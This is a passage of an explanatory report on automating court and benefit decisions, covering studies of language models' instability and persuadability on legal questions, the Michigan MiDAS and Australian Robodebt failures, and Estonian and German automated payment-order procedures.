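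It's hard to say whether a 72% win rate is too high. Senior judges had disagreed on these cases, and good argument ought to matter most in cases like that. The effect is presumably smaller where the law is clear, but the experiment didn't test this. There is also no human figure to compare it with. Suttle (2026), in *Judge Dread?*, an article for the Law Society of Ireland, accepts that nobody knows whether judges are more or less persuadable than these models, because finding out would mean experimenting on judges.

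Suttle worries that a persuadable model would favour whoever can pay for the best advocate, human or AI. The results partly ease that worry, because the widest gap was usually between GPT-4o and GPT-5.1, two models from the same company, and switching to a newer model costs far less than hiring a barrister. But people without lawyers often write their own statements, and the experiment didn't test such statements against a polished argument.

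### Asking the same question twice

In *LLMs Provide Unstable Answers to Legal Questions*, Blair-Stanek and Van Durme (2025) tested whether language models give the same answer when asked the same legal question repeatedly. They compare the models to James Shull, a Virginia judge whom the state's Supreme Court removed from the bench after he settled a child custody question by tossing a coin. They turned 500 split decisions of US federal appeals courts into short questions, with the names changed, and put each question to three models 20 times in identical words, with the models' randomness setting at zero. If even one of the 20 answers named a different winner, they counted the model as unstable on that question.

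| Model | Questions with unstable answers |
|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 | 50.4% |
| GPT-4o | 43.0% |
| o1 (50 questions only) | 28% |
| Claude 3.5 | 10.6% |

OpenAI's o1 doesn't allow users to turn its randomness down, so its figure isn't quite comparable.

Instability on half the questions is less serious than it sounds, because a split of 19 to 1 counts the same as a split of 10 to 10. Nearly unanimous splits were especially common for Gemini 1.5 and GPT-4o. A legal expert who read pairs of contradictory answers found no unsound analysis in any of them; the model had weighed the arguments differently. Different judges also weigh arguments differently, but people would lose confidence in a single judge who reached opposite decisions in the same case on the same day.

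The three models in the main test date from 2024, and newer ones still vary. Suttle and Lillis came closest to a retest when they had their judge models decide the 15 appeals repeatedly without any arguments. Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave its most common answer 97% of the time, GPT-5.1 93% and Gemini 3.1 Pro 92%. *Same Scores, Different Decisions* (2026) tested models on labelling contracts, which should be easier than deciding a contested appeal. Gemini 3.5 Flash still gave inconsistent answers on 6 of 90 labels under one set of instructions and 9 of 90 under another.

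This background variation complicates the results on order. *JudgeSense* (2026) points out that a model can give different answers to identical text, so a prompt change may not be the cause of a different answer. If Claude Sonnet 4.5 gives its usual answer 97% of the time, two runs should disagree in at most about 6% of cases. Reversing the order changed 18% of its decisions, so the order probably did matter. If Gemini 3.1 Pro gives its usual answer 92% of the time, two runs could disagree in up to 15% of cases, which is more than the 11% that changed when the order was reversed. Those changes could be random variation, although Suttle and Lillis conclude that order affects the models generally.

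A court could hide this kind of instability by running each case only once, or by setting up the software to always give the same answer to identical text. Neither would do much to make decisions consistent, because two claimants with the same facts will word their filings differently. It matters more whether the answer stays the same when the wording changes.

### Changing the words or the model

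In the best-known test of wording, *Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models Are Unreliable Judges*, the law professor Jonathan Choi generated 2,000 paraphrases of each of five questions about the meaning of legal texts. According to *Prompting from the bench* (Purushothama, Min and colleagues, 2025), he found that phrasing considerably affected the answers across various models and training methods. Choi's tests predate that paper, published in October 2025, so they don't cover the newest models.

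Purushothama and colleagues put 138 insurance disputes to 14 open models and GPT-4, in nine forms that a person would treat as equivalent, such as asking for "no or yes" in place of "yes or no". In one dispute, a contractor insured for "landscaping" installs a trampoline in a family's garden, the daughter is later injured on it, and the model must decide whether the policy covers him. Small changes in wording could produce very different conclusions. The researchers warn that interested parties could exploit this weakness. A court should therefore expect some people to write their filings to influence the model.

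Some of this sensitivity may come from the testing. *Flaw or Artifact?* (Hua, Tang and colleagues, 2025) argues that much of the reported sensitivity to phrasing comes from how researchers score answers. Purushothama and colleagues scored the probability of the first word of each answer, which isn't how a court would use a model. They checked this method against the full answers and considered it more reliable.

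Newer models' decisions seem steadier, but the evidence is thin. Posner and Saran reworded GPT-5's instructions once in the car accident case, even telling it that it was in an experiment, and it still followed the law every time. They didn't change the facts or arguments. In *How Does Thinking Mode Change LLM Moral Judgments?* (2026), GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and three other models each gave the same verdict on both wordings in at least nine of the ten pairs tested, but this was a small test and used moral dilemmas rather than legal cases. However, in *Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge* (October 2026), where models graded other models' answers, rewording the instructions changed their verdicts more than human graders differed from one another.

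*Prompt Lottery* also found that combining the verdicts from several wordings made them much more reliable. A court could run each case in several wordings and in both orders, and send it to a judge whenever the winner changed. On appeals as hard as those in Suttle and Lillis's study, the order test alone would send about one in six of GPT-5.1's cases to a judge. The share should be lower in routine claims, and the cases that reached a judge would tend to be the close ones.

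Changing the model can matter more than changing the words. Among Blair-Stanek and Van Durme's three main models, any two disagreed about the winner in 21% to 30% of answers. In the Wyoming version of the car accident case, GPT-4.1 and GPT-5 disagreed every time, with $500,000 at stake. A court might not be able to choose when to switch models. Google withdrew Gemini 3 Pro during Suttle and Lillis's study, so they ran their later tests on Gemini 3.1 Pro. A court could avoid this by running an open model on its own machines, but some of the open models tested were much easier to persuade.

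### How often judges disagree

An unstable model looks bad next to an ideal judge, but the fairer comparison is with real ones. One measure that works for both is the chance that two decisions on the same file differ. In one version of the car accident case, 13 federal judges split seven to six. They form 78 possible pairs, and in 42 of those pairs (54%) the two judges disagreed. The same calculation across all the versions in Posner and Saran's two experiments gives these figures:

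| Case | Who decided | Chance that two decisions differ |
|---|---|---|
| War crimes appeal | 31 federal judges | 33% |
| War crimes appeal | GPT-4o | 21% |
| Car accident | 61 federal judges | 44% |
| Car accident | GPT-5 | 0% |
| Car accident | GPT-4.1 | 0% |

By this measure the models were more consistent than the judges. This compares different judges with repeated runs of the same model, but a party that loses by chance has little reason to care whether a different judge or a different run would have changed the result. The judges were also working quickly, and might disagree less in real cases.

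The split appeals can't provide a similar comparison, since Blair-Stanek and Van Durme chose them because the judges had disagreed. On any panel that split two to one, two of the three possible pairs of judges must disagree. There is no comparable figure for how judges respond to rewording, though psychologists have found that the order of evidence can sway them too.

GPT-4.1's zero is a warning against relying on consistency alone, because it got every Wyoming case wrong.

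### The same mistake in every case

A court that used one model for everything would make many correlated errors, which are errors that tend to occur together. Suppose that 1,000 small claims depend on whether a contract clause required the customer to complain in writing, as in the consultant's claim. Forty judges decide 25 claims each, and each judge has a 10% chance of misreading the clause. On average, four judges misread it and make 100 wrong decisions between them. In about 97% of such courts, the total would be between 25 and 200.

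Now suppose that one model decides all 1,000 claims and also has a 10% chance of misreading the clause. The average number of wrong decisions is again 100, but the model has a 90% chance of getting every claim right and a 10% chance of getting every claim wrong.

The two courts have the same expected error rate, but the model's mistake would be harder to notice, since a thousand identical decisions look like settled law. Once someone finds it, though, the court knows which claims it affected and can reopen them together. Finding the claims that four mistaken judges decided would take much more work.

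Judges' errors aren't independent either. Over half of the judges who erred in South Dakota made the same mistake about where the two friends lived. Judges attend similar law schools, read the same textbooks and follow the same appeal courts. The example with forty judges therefore exaggerates the difference, though using one model for every case is still an extreme form of shared error.

Having a different company's model check the decisions would catch some errors, but probably fewer than one might hope. In Blair-Stanek and Van Durme's study, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 each agreed with the real court slightly more than half the time. If their mistakes had been unrelated, they would have agreed with each other about half the time, but they agreed 79% of the time. Similar training may explain this, or the case summaries may have favoured one side on some questions.

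*A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners* (2026) found a similar pattern in Thailand, where three examiners and 26 models graded the same bar exam answers. When one examiner disagreed with the other two, 22 of the models gave grades at or near the majority's, and only one came close to the dissenter's. The majority may well have been right, but a court that wanted a dissenting view would have been more likely to get one from a third examiner than from another 25 models.

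## Automated benefit decisions in Michigan and Australia

Two governments have repeated one mistake across many thousands of cases, using software far simpler than a language model. Michigan's unemployment agency used a program called MiDAS to decide who had committed fraud. Australia's welfare department used one to decide who owed it money, in a scheme known as Robodebt. Both programs were rule-based, and the agency that ran each one also collected the money. Neither agency was a court, so these cases can't show how accurate a court's AI-only decisions would be. But people could appeal in both places, and investigators later reviewed what had happened, so we know something about how much the appeals corrected.

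### How MiDAS found fraud

MiDAS went live in October 2013 and cost $47 million. The state designed it to run without human intervention, according to FOX 17's *State audit shows unemployment agency’s computer failed* (2016). After five claimants sued the agency's managers and contractors, the federal judge David Lawson described how it worked in a 2020 ruling, the US District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan's *Cahoo v. Fast Enterprises LLC*. He called it "by no means a marvel of artificial intelligence". It followed logic trees, which are fixed sets of if-then rules, and the agency had written them. A fully automated case went like this:

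1. MiDAS compared the wages that employers reported with what claimants had said, and flagged any mismatch.
2. It sent the claimant a questionnaire, by post or through an online account. She had ten days to answer online or fourteen on paper.
3. If she didn't answer in time, MiDAS recorded that she had knowingly misled the agency. If she did answer, certain multiple-choice options led to the same finding, even if she also said that she hadn't given false information on purpose.
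4. It sent notices demanding the benefits back, plus a penalty of two to four times the amount.
5. If she didn't appeal within 30 days, it sent a demand for payment. After that the agency took her tax refunds and then part of her wages.

Fraud requires intent, and MiDAS had no way to determine it. Staff could carry out most of MiDAS's steps themselves, but they used the same logic trees.

Some of the mismatches were false because of how MiDAS calculated weekly pay. Employers reported wages by the quarter, but a person's right to benefits depended on each week. MiDAS divided the quarter's pay evenly between the weeks, so someone who worked in April and lost her job in May appeared to be working in June. The agency found that one of the five claimants, Khadija Cole, had earned exactly $733.45 in every week from early April to late June 2014, though hardly anyone's pay is that regular. It demanded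 that she repay $4,706 in benefits and pay a penalty of $18,824. Cole later admitted fraud in a settlement during her bankruptcy, so hers isn't a clear case of a false accusation. Faulty data was another problem. Government Technology's *Michigan Integrated Data Automated System Experiences 93 Percent Error Rate* describes records of a problem with importing data, which meant that MiDAS often accused people without all the information it needed.

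The agency did not adopt a more careful design proposed by its consultants, CSG, in which the software would only recommend decisions and an examiner would review each one. CSG had also advised the agency to tell claimants what the evidence against them was, but the agency's new questionnaire did not do this. It also left out the old questionnaire's warning that failing to respond would lead to a finding of fraud. Some of CSG's other advice was less favorable to claimants. It urged the agency to change a culture in which staff were reluctant to find fraud, and it came up with the idea of spreading wages.

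### Letters that didn't arrive

The agency treated silence as proof of fraud, so claimants could be found guilty of it because a questionnaire never reached them. In October 2014 the agency mailed one to Michelle Davison at an address she says she had probably left by then. Two weeks later it sent a fraud finding to the same address, and the letter came back as undeliverable. In December she phoned and gave a new address. The agency didn't resend the questionnaire, and in January it issued another fraud finding. Davison says she never received that one either and found out when the agency took her tax refund. She won a late appeal in 2017.

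Other claimants had agreed to paperless notices. Patti Jo Cahoo stopped receiving benefits in June 2013, and the agency opened a fraud case against her in May 2014. It posted a questionnaire to her online account and emailed her a notice to check the account. She admitted that she sometimes deleted the agency's emails because she was no longer seeking benefits. Deleting them was careless, but most people would do the same, and it isn't evidence of whether she had lied a year earlier.

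These failures also affected appeals, because people can't challenge a decision they don't know about. Michigan Public (2015) reported that some claimants first learned of the decision when they lost a tax refund or part of their wages. By then the 30-day appeal period had usually passed, and the agency didn't mention in its notices that it could accept a late appeal for good cause. The state auditor concluded that poor notice had kept people from appealing in time, according to Open Minds' *Michigan’s Automated Unemployment Claims System Wrongly Accused At Least 20,000 Of Fraud* (2017).

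Few people appealed. The Michigan Talent Investment Agency's *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017) reports 4,955 fraud cases that ended in an appeal and 62,784 in which nobody had appealed, an appeal rate of about 7%. The auditor found that judges upheld the agency in only 8% of fraud appeals and reversed, dismissed, changed or sent back the rest. That 92% is a loose overturn rate, not an error rate as Open Minds calls it, because a judge who sends a case back hasn't decided that the finding was wrong.

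### What the review found

The agency stopped making automated fraud findings in August 2015. In a 2021 ruling in the same lawsuit, the US District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan recorded that staff had told the director that MiDAS was finding fraud too often. The agency's head of policy testified that he had advised against the logic trees for fraud and that nobody had listened. In September the US Labor Department warned that an automated system may not decide that someone committed fraud. The director replied that her staff had searched the rules and found no such limit.

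Under pressure from the Labor Department, a congressman and a lawsuit, the agency then reviewed its old findings. Michigan Building Trades (2017) gives the numbers behind the first announcement, and Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017) gives the numbers from partway through the review.

| Announced | Who had made the findings | Findings reviewed | Reversed |
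|---|---|---|---|
| December 2016 | Computer alone | 22,427 | 93% |
| May 2017 | Computer with some staff involvement | 14,454 | 47.5% |
| August 2017 | Computer alone | 40,195 | 85% |
| August 2017 | Computer, then an investigator | 22,589 | 44% |

The August figures are final and cover only cases that nobody had appealed. The agency reversed 43,928 of these findings in total (MIRS News Service, *UIA to refund $20.8M after nearly 70% fraud cases overturned*, 2017), while appeals had dealt with fewer than 5,000.

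A reversal didn't always mean the person owed nothing. The agency said most of these people had received benefits they weren't entitled to but hadn't intended to cheat. Where a finding relied on spread wages, reviewers reversed it unless the employer supplied a weekly breakdown, and employers often didn't. Some of those claimants may have committed fraud that nobody could prove any longer. But an agency that accuses someone of fraud should be able to prove it, and by that standard these findings were wrong.

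The gap between the 85% error rate in computer-only cases and the 44% rate in cases with staff involvement may not be due to human help alone. The agency didn't assign cases to investigators at random, so the two groups probably differed from the start. According to Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *UIA reviewing remaining cases of potential fraud identified by computer* (2017), the cases with staff involvement also included contact with the claimant, so the computer-only group presumably contains more of the people who never answered. The number of computer-only cases also rose from 22,427 to 40,195 between the two announcements, so the agency may have changed how it sorted them.

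The 44% isn't a fair measure of human judgement either. Staff used the agency's logic trees and its spread wages, and in May 2017 the agency blamed spread wages for 72% of the reversals in the staff group. Some of the staff involvement may also have been nominal. An agency witness testified that an examiner had made the fraud findings against another claimant, Kristen Mendyk. But the deciding steps are logged under "batch", the label for changes that MiDAS made automatically, and they took several seconds, sometime between 8 p.m. and 1 a.m.

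### What the claimants got back

The agency said it would refund $20.8 million, less than $500 for each reversed finding, partly because it had never collected many of the penalties. Halfway through its review of the staff group, it owed refunds in only 13% of the reversed cases. Democrats in the state legislature complained that the refunds left out late fees and court costs. MIRS News Service reported that the fund that received the agency's penalties and interest had grown from $3.1 million to $102.5 million in four years. Some people were still trying to get a hearing. WDET's *Hundreds Still Awaiting Vindication After Being Accused of Unemployment Fraud* reported that the agency was contesting the cases of people who had received no notice and had taken over a year to find out what had happened.

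In December 2014, Michigan's Unemployment Insurance Agency told Grant Bauserman that he owed $19,910. He protested online within the deadline, and the hearing office sent his case back to the agency, which still took his tax refund the following June. In September 2015 the agency declared its finding void, and it later returned his money. He sued over the lack of notice and a hearing. Nearly seven years later, the Michigan Supreme Court held by four votes to three in *Bauserman v Unemployment Insurance Agency* (2022) that people can claim damages from the state for violating their constitutional rights, unless the constitution leaves enforcement to another branch of government or that branch provides an adequate remedy. The court took Bauserman's account as true in order to decide whether he could sue, so the ruling doesn't establish that the state violated his rights. About 40,000 workers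 could sue as a result, according to Bloomberg Law's *Workers Can Sue Michigan Over Bogus Unemployment Fraud Findings* (2022).

The agency's managers were harder to hold responsible. Lawson ruled in 2021 that MiDAS's forms hadn't properly told people they were accused of fraud, and he let the claims against two managers go ahead. The US Court of Appeals for the Sixth Circuit ended those claims in *Cahoo v. SAS Institute, Inc* (2023) because the four remaining claimants hadn't shown that the procedures violated clearly established law. This requirement may often protect officials who use new technology, since the law on it is rarely settled when they first use it. Michigan did change its law, which now forbids fraud findings based only on a mismatch identified by a computer.

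### Income averaging in Australia

Robodebt began in 2015 and looked for overpayments going back to 2010–11 (APRA, *Robodebt Royal Commission*, 2024). It used income averaging, which is Michigan's wage spreading applied to a whole year. The tax office knew what a person earned in a year, but benefits depended on what she earned each fortnight. The department divided the annual figure by 26 and treated the result as her fortnightly pay.

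Suppose a woman earns A$2,000 a fortnight for the first half of the tax year, or A$26,000 in total. She then loses her job and claims benefits for the remaining 13 fortnights, correctly reporting that she earned nothing. Suppose also, for simplicity, that the full benefit is A$500 a fortnight and falls by 50 cents for every dollar earned above A$100. She is entitled to the full A$500 each fortnight and receives it.

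Averaging gives her an income of A$1,000 in every fortnight, including those when she had no work. At that income her benefit would fall by half of A$900, or A$450, and she would be entitled to only A$50. Over 13 fortnights her supposed debt is

$$13 \times 0.5 \times (1000 - 100) = 5850$$

She owes nothing, but the system bills her A$5,850. Averaging would have given the right answer if she had earned the same amount all year, but many people claim benefits because their work has stopped or is irregular. To disprove the debt, she would need payslips for the right fortnights, possibly from five years ago. Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform* describes people who couldn't answer the letters because of disadvantage, disability or distress.

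The New Daily (2023) reported that the scheme wrongly recovered more than A$750 million from 381,000 people, and that several people took their own lives while the government was pursuing them for false debts. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme, a public inquiry, found in July 2023 that averaging was inaccurate and, as the department used it, unlawful. Officials had been raising legal concerns since before the scheme began. The social services department raised the need for new legislation in January and February 2015, according to the Law Society Journal, but the proposal that went to cabinet didn't disclose how the government meant to use averaging.

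### Rulings that changed nothing

People could challenge their debts at the Administrative Appeals Tribunal, an independent body that reviewed government decisions. From 2016, the tribunal questioned the legal basis for averaging in a series of decisions, as a minister told parliament in the Australian Department of Social Services' *Questions on the Robodebt Royal Commission*. The scheme ran until November 2019.

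In 2017 Terry Carney, a member of the tribunal, decided several of these cases against the department, which neither appealed nor stopped averaging. The Royal Commission, as quoted in The Canberra Times, found that the department "felt free to reject the reasoning". An appeal would have gone to the tribunal's second tier, where the cases and any findings about averaging would have become public. By not appealing, the department gave up the debt in each case but avoided a public ruling that everyone else could have used. This kept the scheme going, even though a government that doesn't appeal can look as if it has accepted the result.

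Some officials didn't know what the tribunal had decided. The manager of the appeals branch told the Royal Commission that she hadn't read one important ruling, and that nobody could read all 13,000 decisions the tribunal made in a year. Even so, her branch had 400 people, and a simple count of lost cases by subject would have revealed the problem. In Michigan, too, MiDAS kept making fraud findings while judges upheld very few of those that people appealed.

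The Federal Court ended the argument in 2019, when it found the scheme unlawful, and the government agreed to a A$1.2 billion settlement the next year. The Royal Commission recommended measures to stop officials from ignoring tribunal decisions, and called for a legal framework for automation with a clear route to review, as The Standard reported. The Australian Government accepted all of the recommendations, though some only in principle. In a chapter that stayed sealed until 2026, the commission also referred six people, including the former prime minister Scott Morrison, for possible further action, according to the World Socialist Web Site (2026). A referral is not a finding of wrongdoing.

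The Australian and Michigan schemes failed in much the same way. Accusing someone took each agency almost no effort, while answering took time, old records and some understanding of the rules. Many people didn't answer, and others never saw the letter accusing them. The agencies then treated their silence as a reason to collect. The few who appealed could win their own cases without affecting anyone else's, so the agencies had little reason to change a method that was bringing in money.

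### What a language model in a court would change

A language model could read a written explanation, which neither agency's software could do. If Cole had written that she stopped work in May, a model would probably not treat her total pay of about $9,500 for the quarter as proof that she worked in June. It could also request weekly figures from the employer. MiDAS could use only the answers to its multiple-choice questions. A model loses this advantage if the claimant doesn't reply, unless the court requires it to check the agency's evidence in undefended cases as well.

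An independent court also wouldn't keep the penalties, so it would have less reason to prefer a finding of fraud, though a long backlog might still tempt it to close cases quickly. The agency would still bring the claims. If it could file 50,000 of them cheaply, each relying on averaged income, the court would face the same problems of people not answering and letters going to old addresses. Replacing MiDAS with a better decision-maker wouldn't help Davison unless somebody noticed that her letter had come back.

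An AI judge could also apply the unlawful rule. If a court's instructions said that averaged income was good evidence, a model that follows rules as closely as GPT-5 did in the car accident case might accept that evidence every time. A human judge might accept it too, but with many judges, it is more likely that at least one would object, as Carney did.

Courts should respond to lost appeals better than agencies do, because a lower court has to follow the rulings of the courts above it, while an agency that loses before a tribunal can treat the result as a one-off. But an appeal ruling doesn't automatically change a model. Somebody has to read the ruling, change the model's instructions and find the earlier cases that the mistake affected. Michigan switched off its automated findings after its own staff noticed that MiDAS was finding too much fraud. A court that stopped having people read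 routine cases would have fewer staff who could notice such a problem.

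## Debt claims decided without a hearing in Estonia and Germany

In March 2019 the magazine Wired reported that Estonia was designing a "robot judge" for small claims. According to Legal Cheek's *Baltic nation's justice officials call on services of 28-year-old AI whizz*, justice officials had asked Ott Velsberg, the country's chief data officer, for a system that would analyse the documents in disputes under €7,000 and decide the cases on its own. Either side could then have appealed to a human judge.

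Almost three years later, the Estonian Ministry of Justice denied the story in *Estonia does not develop AI Judge* (2022). It called the article misleading and wrote that nobody in the public sector had even had the ambition to develop an AI judge. The ministry was using machine learning in two projects, one to transcribe hearings and one to anonymise decisions. It did plan to automate payment orders, which are court orders to pay a debt. The court issues them on the creditor's application, without a hearing, unless the debtor objects. This plan may be what started the story, but it did not involve a machine reading both sides' documents and deciding who wins.

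As of March 2026, the Oxford Institute of Technology and Justice describes the payment order as semi-automated and available for claims of up to €8,000. Estonia's Judicial Development Plan 2024–2030 would bring AI into the courts in two phases. In the first, AI would translate, transcribe, anonymise and help with drafting and calculating fees. In the second, it would manage simpler procedures, analyse evidence and draft decisions, especially in standardised cases. Judges would keep final responsibility, so the plan mostly concerns AI-drafted decisions. It's less clear what managing a simpler procedure involves, but it might include issuing payment orders fully automatically.

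### How an Estonian court issues a payment order

Estonia has had the procedure since 2006. It works like this:

1. The creditor applies online to a single department of Pärnu County Court. It states who owes the money, how much and why, and briefly describes the evidence it could use at a trial. It doesn't have to send the contract or any other document.
2. The court has ten working days to decide on the application, according to Baltic News' *Payday lenders do not fear collapse after courts stop processing payment orders*. Software tracks the deadlines and generates the documents. Court officials check matters such as jurisdiction and the debtor's address.
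3. If the application is in order, the court sends the debtor a proposal to pay.
4. The debtor has 15 days to object.
5. If the debtor objects, the case can move to ordinary proceedings, where a judge looks at the evidence. If the debtor does nothing, the court issues the payment order, and the creditor can take it straight to a bailiff.

Nobody has to sign the documents that the software generates, yet the order is as enforceable as a judgment. The debtor may not realise how little human attention the case has had. Härmand (2023), an Estonian judge, writes in *AI Systems' Impact on the Recognition of Foreign Judgements* that people reading the courts' website can only make an educated guess that the process is semi-automated.

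Nobody does a judge's work in Estonia's payment order procedure, so software hasn't taken that work over. Kalamees, Sein and Saare (2025) call the procedure extremely formal in *Euroopa Liidu liikmesriikide maksekäsumenetluse regulatsiooni ning Euroopa Kohtu praktika analüüs*, a comparison of payment orders in several EU countries. The court doesn't establish the facts or assess whether the claim is justified, and the official has no discretion. A clerk could have issued the same orders by hand, only more slowly. The procedure was easy to automate because the law had already removed the judging.

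The shares below are calculated from the 2025 results that Külli Luha, an analyst at the justice ministry, gives in the courts' yearbook. Maintenance claims use the same procedure and are a useful comparison.

| Outcome in 2025 | Debt claims | Share | Maintenance claims | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Granted | 21,451 | 63.2% | 397 | 42.6% |
| Moved to ordinary proceedings | 7,497 | 22.1% | 344 | 36.9% |
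| Dismissed | 750 | 2.2% | 12 | 1.3% |
| Closed | 4,236 | 12.5% | 179 | 19.2% |
| Total | 33,934 | 100% | 932 | 100% |

The debt claims took 60 days on average. Ordinary civil cases decided on the merits took 385 days, but those cases are contested, so the difference doesn't measure how much time the procedure saves.

The 22% is the closest figure to an objection rate, though courts may move some cases for other reasons, and some of the closed cases may also have involved an objection. An objection comes before the order and prevents it, so this isn't an appeal rate. The courts rejected only one debt claim in 45, so protection against a bad claim depends almost entirely on the debtor objecting. Debtors in maintenance cases seem more willing to object, perhaps because they know the other person and will have to keep paying for years.

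### Why the courts stopped granting payday loan claims

The procedure worked badly for payday loans, which are small, expensive and usually short-term. Before making a loan, a lender must check that the borrower can afford it. A borrower who can't repay may not know about this duty, or that the lender's failure to check could help her in court.

In a 2014 ruling quoted in Tarvis and Volens (2025), *Tarbijakrediidi aktuaalsed probleemid*, Estonia's Supreme Court warned parliament that payday borrowers typically know little about the law, so many of those entitled to protection might never get it. The court was most concerned about cases in which the debtor takes no part, particularly payment orders. Since 2018, courts have had to refuse a payment order if the loan costs more than the law allows or if the default interest in the lender's standard terms is too high. A program can check such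 limits if the creditor gives it the right numbers, but checking whether a lender looked properly into a borrower's income and other debts is much harder.

In November 2023 the Supreme Court held that a lender must prove that it lent responsibly even when it applies for a payment order, and that the court must check this without waiting for the borrower to complain. The court officials couldn't carry out this new duty, because the creditor doesn't have to file the loan contract, let alone its records of the borrower's finances.

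The courts then agreed to stop processing such claims for the time being, according to ERR News' *Estonian courts stop processing expedited payment orders in payday loan cases*. Härmand, who heads the civil division of Harju District Court, said lenders were ignoring the principles of responsible lending and that with payment orders "we're just creating more debtors". She is probably right about the cases judges had seen, but neither she nor the ministry said how many loans broke the rules. Jonna Pechter, the head of the lender Bigbank, replied that her company always checks a borrower's background and that expectations of banks had grown over time. She also acknowledged that some lenders pay out immediately without further analysis.

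Applications for payment orders of all kinds fell by 34.3% in 2025, to 31,120. The law firm NJORD cites 45,566 applications in 2020. The courts decided 58% fewer consumer credit claims by this procedure in 2025 than in 2023, so they hadn't stopped completely. Kalamees and colleagues mention that courts now ask for the loan contract in some consumer credit cases, which may be how some of the remaining claims get through.

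Lenders could still sue in the ordinary way, but most of the missing applications don't seem to have been replaced by lawsuits within the year. Luha's figures imply about 16,200 fewer payment order applications than in 2024 but only about 2,300 more ordinary civil cases. Some lenders may have delayed, settled, sold the debts or lent less. A court that makes claiming very cheap will probably receive claims that nobody would otherwise have brought.

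The lenders said they could adapt, and asked for clear, automatic checks of responsible lending, Baltic News reported. That request is reasonable, because a lender can't easily follow a standard it learns about only when a judge rejects its claim. In May 2026 Jüri Puust of the Estonian Banking Association told two committees of the Riigikogu, Estonia's parliament, that planned changes to the procedure went partly beyond what EU case law required, and that other member states had no comparable ban.

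The government has also tried to prevent bad loans before they lead to court claims. Liisa Pakosta, the justice minister, told ERR News that AI would screen loan applicants and that a lender who lends improperly shouldn't be able to collect. A new credit register should help prevent excessive lending and reduce the courts' workload, according to Деловые ведомости's *Новый реестр избавит от лишних кредитов* (2026). The register may matter more than anything the courts do with AI, because a lender's failure to consult it would be easy to prove.

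### Germany's automated procedure

Germany runs a much larger version of this system, the *Mahnverfahren*. According to Statistisches Landesamt Baden-Württemberg's *Modernisierung Online-Mahnverfahren* (2024), the automated procedure began at the local court in Stuttgart on 1 October 1982. That court has since processed about 30 million cases automatically and issued more than 20 million enforcement orders. Creditors wait 42 days on average between applying and getting an enforcement order.

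The computer checks the form of the claim but not its merits. The application has to name the parties, the court that would hear a dispute, and a definite sum of money, of any size, that is due or soon will be. If the consultant with the £7,000 bill worked in Germany, she would pick a type of claim from a numbered list, enter the date and number of her invoice, and tick a box to confirm that she had done the work. The online form would warn her about implausible entries. The company's complaint that half the sessions were useless would come up only if the company objected.

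Creditors gain nothing by adding attachments to their applications. The local court in Hagen has treated machine-processed applications with attachments as defective, because its staff have no time to go through them by hand. Legal commentators think the court should ignore the attachments instead.

German law bars a consumer lender from using the procedure if the yearly cost of the loan was more than 12 percentage points above the official base rate when the borrower signed. With the base rate set in July 2025, the limit was 13.27%. This weakens the Estonian bankers' comparison with other countries a little, although Germany's rule is much narrower than refusing all payday loan claims. A lender that charged 10% and never asked whether the borrower had a job could still use the procedure.

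A court officer is formally in charge of each case and is named on every order, but doesn't normally see the application. The officer can step in at any stage, and some cases can't continue without a human decision. In a routine case, though, a machine produces an enforceable order that no human has approved. This is still rule-based automation, since the software never reads an argument. The printed name offers even less protection than a judge's hurried signature on an AI draft, because nobody expects the officer to have read the file.

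The debtor, or a representative, gets two chances to object:

- After the court serves the first notice, the *Mahnbescheid*, the debtor has two weeks to object in writing and needn't give a reason. The creditor then has to take the claim to an ordinary court if it wants to continue.
- If the debtor doesn't object, the creditor can ask for an enforcement order, the *Vollstreckungsbescheid*, which has the same force as a default judgment. The debtor has another two weeks from receiving it to object, and the case then goes to an ordinary court.

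The second chance helps people who put the first letter aside or didn't understand it. It helps less if both letters go to an old address, as happened to some benefit claimants in Michigan. German law partly addresses this problem by barring creditors from the procedure if they could serve the first notice only by public announcement.

Four of Germany's sixteen states handled roughly 2.7 million payment order cases in 2023. North Rhine-Westphalia, the most populous state, had 1,802,138 cases in 2025, up from 1,272,211 in 2021, according to JM NRW's *Geschäftsentwicklung der Mahnsachen vor den Amtsgerichten* (2026). In Hesse, the number rose by 43% in two years, from 429,312 to 614,987, according to Justizministerium Hessen's *Übersicht über den Geschäftsanfall in der ordentlichen Gerichtsbarkeit* (2026). Justizblatt Rheinland-Pfalz's *Übersicht über ausgewählte Geschäfte in der Justiz im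 Jahr 2023* (2024) gives 434,387 for Rhineland-Palatinate in 2023. Baden-Württemberg had about 337,000 that year.

Most applicants use the procedure as part of their work. Private individuals filed about 15,000 of Baden-Württemberg's applications in 2023, or 4%. Companies filed 195,000, lawyers and debt collectors 112,000, and public authorities the rest. Many creditors have accounting software that can produce the applications directly from their records, while debtors are often dealing with a court letter for the first time.

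These official figures count applications, not objections, so they don't give a rate to compare with Estonia's 22%. Stuttgart issued enforcement orders in about two-thirds of its cases. The remaining third or so includes every first-stage objection, as well as every case in which the debtor paid or the creditor gave up. In North Rhine-Westphalia, claimants brought 211,809 ordinary civil cases to the local courts in 2025, according to JM NRW's *Geschäftsentwicklung der Zivilprozesssachen vor den Amtsgerichten* (2026). Even if all of them had begun as payment orders, they would amount to fewer than one in eight payment order cases. This isn't a firm limit, because larger claims go to the regional courts and some disputes move to other states, but probably only a small minority of German payment orders ever lead to a trial.

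### What a debtor's silence shows

Many of these claims are probably right, though the low rate of objections doesn't prove that most are. Most people who get a court letter about an unpaid phone bill did have the phone, and someone who has already paid has good reason to write back.

But this reasoning works only if people with a good defence are much more likely to object than people without one. As an example with invented numbers, suppose two groups of creditors each file 1,000 claims. The first group keeps careful records, and the second lends to anyone who asks.

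| | Careful creditors | Careless lenders |
|---|---|---|
| Claims that are justified | 900 | 500 |
| Objections to justified claims | 90 (10%) | 50 (10%) |
| Claims that aren't justified | 100 | 500 |
| Objections to unjustified claims | 60 (60%) | 100 (20%) |
| Orders issued after silence | 850 | 850 |
| Orders that are wrong | 40 (5%) | 400 (47%) |

The court sees 150 objections and 850 orders in both columns, even though almost all of one group's orders are right and nearly half of the other's are wrong. The court therefore can't tell from the objection rate which kind of creditor it is dealing with.

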